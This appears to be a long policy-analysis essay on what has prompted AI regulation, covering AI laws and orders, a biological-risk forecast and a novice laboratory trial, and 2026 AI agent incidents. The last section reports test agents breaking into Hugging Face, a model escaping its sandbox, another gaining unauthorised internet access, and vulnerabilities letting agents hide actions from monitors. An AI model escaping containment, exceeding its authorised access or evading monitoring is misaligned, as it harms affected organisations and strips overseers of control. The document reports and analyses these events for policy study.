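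This reading seems right about when governments acted but much weaker about what they did. The ChatGPT of 2022 could not give serious help with a biological weapon or escape human control, so its abilities alone would have given officials little reason to found an institute to test for those dangers. Those concerns came from people reasoning about later models. Most likely, ChatGPT drew governments' attention, and forecasters, whose arguments were ready, influenced how governments responded, though there is no way to check what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT.

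### Europe's compute threshold

European lawmaking offers a partial check because it began before ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, with no rules aimed at general-purpose models. Member states started discussing such models before ChatGPT appeared, but the separate regime for the most powerful ones came out of the negotiations of 2023. ChatGPT therefore probably changed the content of the law, although it didn't start the effort.

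The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways for the regulator to cover models below this threshold. The regulator can consider other measures, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models that the threshold misses.

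A compute threshold is a kind of forecast. Anyone with the records can count operations before testing the model, but the count matters only if more computing brings more danger. Scaling laws support the link between computing and performance but provide little evidence about the link between performance and harm. The EU AI Act's preamble lists foreseeable dangers, including help with chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and does not cite any past accident as a reason for the rules. The rules have bound developers since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers under them starts on 2 August 2026.

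### California's veto, and the law that came after it

California's legislature came closest to acting on a forecast alone when it passed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and refrain from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the computing cost for a first offence and 30 percent after that. Wiener didn't claim that any such harm had occurred. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

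Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's design. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models could be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which is close to what forecasters call trend extrapolation.

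These objections may not have decided the matter. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which used the kind of threshold he had criticised. It also applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations, and it puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The biggest change was in the burden on companies. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing for a model could have faced a first fine of up to $10 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had fought the earlier bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Officials who say the evidence is too thin may therefore also be objecting to the cost of the remedy.

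The report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Newsom had commissioned after the veto, came between the two bills. It treats prediction and modelling as legitimate evidence for policy alongside observed harms. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues found that since their March 2025 draft, developers had reported "capability jumps" relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

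The findings that open SB 53 mention no incident. In the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the legislature cites the report, testimony at its hearings and "advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk". The Assembly committee's analysis, which members had 18 days before Newsom signed the bill, cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much computing to train as models had in 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. It also quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that artificial general intelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and cited the *AI 2027* scenario in a footnote.

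The same staff also relied on experiments. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another experiment, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-design system, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. The staff acknowledged that experts disagree about how much such laboratory results show. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove needless or ineffective, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. A forecast supported by measured capabilities therefore prompted SB 53, and the documents don't allow us to separate the influence of the two more clearly.

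*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) gives another reason, calling the law particularly important because the federal government had failed to enact comprehensive policy. This explains why California acted instead of Congress, but not why anyone needed to act.

California's SB 53 has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The state cannot use the law to stop a release. During the bill's passage, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and narrowed the incidents that developers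 have to report within 15 days. Although the law rests largely on expectations of harm, most of the remaining incident categories require actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

### An attack that produced no law

On 13 November 2025, six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Forecasters had predicted this kind of incident. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points.

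Members of Congress asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, but Congress passed no frontier AI law in the months after the disclosure. This suggests that incidents don't reliably prompt legislation. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which was if anything a step away from regulation. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the campaign even if it had been in force, since nobody was known to have died and no one had shown damage anywhere near $1 billion.

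New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December. The incident cannot have inspired the bill, because the legislature had passed it in June, five months before anyone outside Anthropic heard of the campaign. But the incident may have made it easier for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign. When she did, she presented the bill as building on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind. The Act binds large developers from 1 January 2027.

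A single incident is limited evidence, and this one had few visible victims. But it shows that an AI-run attack on real organisations, publicly attributed to a rival power, was not enough to produce a law.

### Mythos Preview and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that in its own tests a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access only to organisations that could use the model to repair their own software. As far as was publicly known, criminals had not used it to attack anyone.

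The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until then, according to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026). On 17 April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials met Amodei and discussed the model. By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting every new model before it reached the market, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the vetting mandatory.

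The plan then shrank. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a voluntary version on 20 May. A draft from that month, seen by Gold's colleagues at CNN, gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, he said he disliked parts of the text and worried about losing ground to China, and his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly objected to him in person. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the review period to 30 days.

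The order requires nothing of AI developers. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the duties to federal agencies:

- Within 30 days they must strengthen the defences of government networks and, with companies that volunteer, set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.
- Within 60 days they must create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model".
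- In the same 60 days they must design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

The text rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or permit for AI models. The 30 days are a period before release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public gets access, though some press accounts describe them as a period before public release.

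Trump's executive order doesn't mention Mythos or any incident, only capabilities that "introduce new national security considerations". The evidence that Mythos prompted the order comes from journalists and lawyers, whose accounts agree. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the administration's approach. Business Standard reports more cautiously that Mythos led officials to speed up AI policy work they had already begun. The order's content supports this account. Its benchmark covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, as one would expect if a hacking model had prompted it.

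Trump abolished Biden's requirement that companies report test results, a measure based largely on expectations. Seventeen months later, and about two months after a demonstration, he adopted a measure inviting companies to hand over models. PPC Land points out that this is close to the Biden requirement, though the resemblance is loose because the new measure is voluntary and covers models rather than test results.

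By 13 June, less than two weeks after officials disclaimed any power to license models under the order, the government had used a different power, export controls, to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers. Gilman attributes this short-lived suspension to Fable 5's test results.

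### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its supporters gave nearly every kind of reason for it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the signing ceremony, where the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, insisted that the harms were not theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and he alluded to Mythos. Pritzker and the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, complained that Congress had not acted.

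These events may have won votes, but they don't explain most of the Illinois law's text. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled in significant part on California's and New York's, which passed before Mythos existed. The main addition is a yearly independent audit, similar to a requirement that California's lawmakers had removed the year before. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged a limit of the audit. An auditor checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework, so a developer with a poor framework could pass and still release something dangerous.

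OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this bill, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's representative told state senators that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could point towards a national standard. Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties don't begin until 1 January 2028.

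### The triggers compared

| Measure | Date | Trigger | Binding force on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk | May 2023 | Warning about the future | None |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Existing harms and forecasts, after ChatGPT | Reporting duty, revoked January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration and UK institute | November 2023 | Forecasts, after ChatGPT | None |
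| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | Forecasts, after ChatGPT | Binding from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Forecasts | None |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Forecasts and measured capabilities | Binding from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | California's example and federal inaction | Binding from January 2027 |
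| Trump's executive order | June 2026 | Measured capability (Mythos Preview) | None |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Measured capability, by Gilman's account | Binding, lifted within weeks |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Earlier state laws, incidents and Mythos | Binding from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

Europe and California both imposed binding rules on developers without a crisis, if a crisis means serious harm. By that definition, the claim that governments act only after crises is false for these three years. A sponsor in Illinois was the only one to point to deaths, and the bill he was defending mostly followed earlier laws.

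The stricter claim, that a forecast alone never prompts a binding or burdensome measure, still holds, but only narrowly. The European rules came after ChatGPT's release, and laboratory results helped to justify SB 53. Legislators came closest to acting on a forecast alone with SB 1047, which never became law. The broader claim, that forecasts prompt action only after a crisis, holds only if ChatGPT's release counts as a crisis, even though ChatGPT was a popular product that had done no serious harm.

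The weak form of the claim, that forecasts seldom prompt action by themselves, fits the table well, since some demonstration or test result nearly always helped. Incidents have no better record, as no one can trace a law to the espionage campaign. Governments responded fastest to measured capabilities, with an order about two months after Mythos Preview and export controls within days of Fable 5's release. The laws based on forecasts took years and mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks, but they are still in force. There are few cases, and federal officials were behind both fast responses, so these differences may reflect how presidents and legislatures work more than what prompted them to act.

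The table also leaves out every forecast that governments read and ignored, so it cannot show how often forecasts succeed. A law based on forecasts may also come too late. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027 if nobody slows development, and the first yearly audits under the Illinois law would come after that.

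## What happened when AI met the condition in a biological-risk forecast?

In July 2025 researchers published a forecast of how much one advance in AI would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic, but the advance had already happened a few months earlier. The case is the clearest test so far of a conditional forecast, because outsiders can check when the condition was met and who acted afterwards. A later laboratory trial gives some evidence on whether the risk rose as much as the forecast implied.

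### The forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of harm from dangerous organisms) and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years.

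Participants then considered thirteen ways AI might have improved by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent if that happened, five times the baseline. The generalists gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Because each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

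The test covers how to carry out virology experiments and how to fix ones that have gone wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote the questions, which are hard even for specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, gives the experts' accuracy as 21.1 percent on the questions that don't need images. An AI system that scores higher than the experts has a lot of practical knowledge, but the test involves no laboratory work.

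The researchers also asked how much protective measures would reduce the risk. For this question the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which raised their median estimate to 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed two measures: AI companies would keep their models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected the measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The fall was from 1.25 percent, not from the 1.5 percent that appears shortly before the 0.4 percent in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

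### The condition came true early

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI with the virologists, and found that OpenAI's model o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, only months after the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, which was strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

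This is the same error as in the 2022 tournament, but here it also undermines the baseline. The 0.3 percent already allowed for some chance that AI would pass the test. If p is that chance and r is the risk if AI does not pass, then:

0.3 = p × 1.5 + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20 percent. A forecaster who held both median views must therefore have thought the condition unlikely. On learning that AI had met it, she should have raised her estimate from 0.3 percent towards 1.5 percent. Taken at face value, the forecast now implied a fivefold rise in the risk, although a group's medians need not fit this arithmetic exactly, because each may come from a different person.

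### What the companies did

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use for biological and other weapons, as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the agent "High" for biological and chemical risk and applied the safeguards that went with that rating.

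Both companies acted without waiting for an attack or for proof that their models could help a novice. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, reports that several leading developers have concluded that, without safeguards, their models might give such help. She adds that these safeguards are voluntary and that developers share no standard for them. When the experts gave their 0.4 percent estimate, they assumed that frontier models would be required to stay closed, so two companies' voluntary steps only partly satisfy that half of the assumption.

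### DNA screening, twenty years on

The other half concerns companies that make DNA to order. Screening means checking whether an ordered sequence resembles something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The idea is much older than modern AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2004 proposal to screen all orders. In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA to show how little control there was. That December, a federal advisory board recommended that the government fund only researchers who bought from companies that screened. The White House did this in April 2024, more than seventeen years later.

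The first stage of the 2024 rules was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The American government put one of the two protections in doubt just as AI met the condition. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline.

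NTI considers the new policy stronger than the old one. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software instead of letting sellers vouch for themselves. Laboratory machines that make DNA will have to block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

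But the policy covers only buyers who receive federal money for life sciences, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives none. It also depends on an agency that may not get the funds to carry it out. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports reactions that *Science* collected from specialists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but wanted companies to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it leaves out the machines that laboratories already own, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without synthetic DNA.

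Only Congress can close most of these gaps for the American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to regulate the security of DNA synthesis, and NTI was still urging Congress to pass a law in November. The industry is not the obstacle. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, supports binding rules because sellers who skip screening can take business from those who do it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting compulsory screening, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed that June.

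Other governments have not gone much further. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that Britain has voluntary guidance, a New Zealand bill has stalled, and the European Union may adopt a compulsory scheme in 2027. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 sellers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. The legal requirement on which the experts' 0.4 percent figure depended therefore did not exist in late 2026.

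### Cause or coincidence?

The forecast's one clear effect was the comparison between AI and the virologists. Williams and colleagues ran it because of the 1.5 percent estimate, and it showed that AI had passed a point most participants had expected to be five or more years away. Forecasts may, more often than anyone notices, help researchers decide what to measure next.

It is much less likely that the forecast prompted the companies to act. Anthropic acted about two months before the study appeared. Someone may have shown the company early results, but Anthropic was already testing its own models and had promised to add safeguards if they became dangerously capable, so it didn't need the forecast. OpenAI acted in the month of publication, which left little time for the study to influence safeguards that take a while to build. Models' rising scores on biological tests probably led to both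 the study and the safeguards, because they worried the companies and gave the researchers their reason for asking the questions.

For DNA screening, the dates offer even less evidence that the forecast prompted action. Mehta and Hopkins list 25 American policy actions on screening between 2006 and February 2026. Only two, a Senate bill and a Californian one, came after July 2025. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the political momentum to experiments that rebuilt pathogens, the coronavirus pandemic, fear of AI-assisted weapons and the industry's support. The November 2026 policy carried out an order that Trump had signed before the study appeared. The policy's timing and content can be explained without the forecast, although the 1.5 percent figure may have given campaigners a useful number. AI may well have added urgency, since 王 links the policy to growing concern about it.

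### A trial in the laboratory

The companies and the forecasters had both reasoned from AI's knowledge. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether this knowledge helped people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. Between June and August 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

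The trial is directly relevant to the forecast because the available models included o3, which had met the forecast's condition. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the same virology test.

AI did not help novices complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person does not suggest that AI reduced their chances either. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly so in statistical terms, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

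AI may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also did not cover models released after August 2025 or people who already had training, who may be better able to use a model's answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case. The result does suggest that the mid-2025 models were unlikely to give novices a very large benefit.

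### The forecasters were wrong in the other direction

Before the results came out, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to survey expectations. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of novices to finish without AI and 27 percent to finish with it. So forecasters who had underestimated AI's test scores overestimated how much AI would help novices.

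The virologists were furthest off, expecting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, while the superforecasters expected 8 percent and 16 percent. But both groups expected AI to add a similar amount, 8 to 10 percentage points. The virologists' larger mistake was overestimating what beginners can do without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is to learn. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

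The same survey asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. By the time of the survey, the researchers had announced that AI had matched the top virology team, so if the new panel had accepted the earlier experts' reasoning, its estimate should have been near 1.5 percent. Its median was only 0.3 percent, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is loose because the panels were different and more than a third of the new one were superforecasters. Still, three-quarters of the new panel gave 1 percent or less.

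Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. This seems a reasonable response to a small trial of models that developers were already replacing.

### Why the score rose without the expected danger

Experts wrote the virology test's questions in technical language, but a beginner has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, models often gave incorrect details on one of the harder tasks, and participants could not reliably correct them. People who used AI more did no better on the only task that enough participants completed to allow a comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

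An attacker also needs more than knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) pointed out that nobody had good models or measurements of how access to information raises the risk across all the steps from planning to release. The trial measured one more of these steps, but it supplied the materials and the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

A less obvious reason is that the experts may have read more into the conditional question than it stated. Most of them expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, so to suppose that it passed by early 2026, they had to imagine AI improving much faster than they expected. They may have assumed that it had also become much better at guiding beginners, designing experiments and running laboratory equipment. If so, their 1.5 percent estimate included the danger from those advances too. In fact, AI passed the test without at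 least some of them. The estimate could have been reasonable when they gave it and still have been too high once AI passed the test in this way.

None of this proves that the risk stayed at 0.3 percent. The 1.5 percent forecast covered every kind of attacker, and a model that can solve experts' problems may be most dangerous when used by someone with training.

### Choosing a better condition

The two panels together give some idea of which conditions carry information about danger.

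| Panel | What forecasters assumed | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2025 study | Nothing further | 0.3% |
| Experts in the 2025 study | AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| Experts in the 2025 study | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Experts in the 2025 study | As above, with safeguards and compulsory screening | 0.4% |
| Later panel | Nothing further, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
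| Later panel | Nothing further, after the trial's results | 0.2% |
| Later panel | In a new trial, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Later panel | In a new trial, half of the novices succeed | 1.3% |

The 2025 experts were at least as alarmed by a high score on a written test as by half of non-experts being able to make a virus, which is odd because the score is much weaker evidence of what people can do. The most natural explanation is that they took the score as a sign of practical ability, which novices then did not show in the trial. However, the gap between the two estimates is small enough to be noise, and matching a top team might also help attackers who want something worse than influenza. The two panels agree more closely when the condition describes what people can do, with estimates of 1.25 and 1.3 percent.

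A condition should therefore be as close to the harm as can safely be measured, and it should specify who is using the AI and whether its safeguards are on. Forecasters should also estimate the risk for combinations of results. If forecasters in the 2025 study had estimated the risk when AI passes the virology test but gives novices little help in a laboratory, officials would have had an estimate for the situation the trial suggested.

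The drawback of relying on trials is that they are slow. Researchers can give a new model a written test soon after its release, whereas this trial ran for eight weeks and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended. An agency that needs years to set up DNA screening can't wait for a trial of every model. It makes more sense to use the written test as an early warning that triggers inexpensive, reversible precautions and funding for a trial, and to hold back the most expensive measures until there is evidence about people. The trial also has to be large enough for a null result to be informative, and this one was not.

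Parry and colleagues have already collected predictions for a repeat of the trial. The median forecaster expects 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. A result near 25 percent would mean that forecasters had underestimated AI again, this time on a measure they linked to a higher risk of an outbreak.

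## What changed after the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic and other companies also disclosed that agents they were testing had entered real systems without permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by late October. The accounts describe no deaths or very large losses, so the incidents fell short of serious harm.

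Companies and governments did a great deal in the next five months. AI systems were also taking over more of the work of AI research during that time, which worried many of the same people, so the incidents can't be credited with the whole response. A measure most clearly came from the incidents if nobody had drafted it earlier and its backers gave the incidents as their reason. These criteria don't show whether the measure is binding.

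### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), including chief executives and chief scientists, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing "automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves.

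The signatories' request was modest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reads the statement as a request to prepare for later coordination, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Earlier campaigns asked for much more. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a pause on advanced AI development. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) examined why experts had signed it. In 2025 the institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The 2026 statement differed mainly in its signatories, whose own employers would have to slow down.

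The attack may have helped the organisers collect signatures, but the statement was about a different danger. Fortune (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, among the researchers' central concerns. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to unsettling leaps in capability over the summer. The organisers had also probably started before anyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, because eight days is a short time to agree on a text and circulate it through four companies.

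The signatories wanted a government involved because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. Axios reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said the day after the launch that he had discussed a "need" to slow AI development. Even if the companies agreed about the danger, these incentives would not change.

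On 12 September, Amodei wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace within the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. The essay was not binding, although Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Anthropic had already begun, since METR's researchers must have arrived by about 20 August for the eleven-week study they published in November.

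### The training pauses

The training pauses have the most direct link to the incidents. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that this came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running models. The pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The incident may not have been the only trigger, because OpenAI had also said that month that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

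Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI began its second pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. It stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

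OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and outsiders had limited means of checking. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

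In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The immediate trigger was a test result, and OpenAI acted before customers had the model. The incidents probably made that result harder to dismiss, since agents that exceeded their authority had embarrassed the company all summer.

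Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had already described a scheme for such pauses by 2024. Under the scheme, a developer pauses certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then learn of the result and pause related work too, which is meant to reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone. OpenAI and Anthropic instead each decided what to stop and when to resume.

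### The White House accord

The Trump administration was already discussing rules for frontier models when the incidents became public, and had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Fortune reports that officials then decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate such models. These restrictions probably caused more of the confusion than the attack on Hugging Face did.

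On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems.
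- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise to stop models from hacking closely matches the July attack, so the incidents are a likely reason it was included. The audits have an earlier source in the Illinois law, which provided for them and was signed ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

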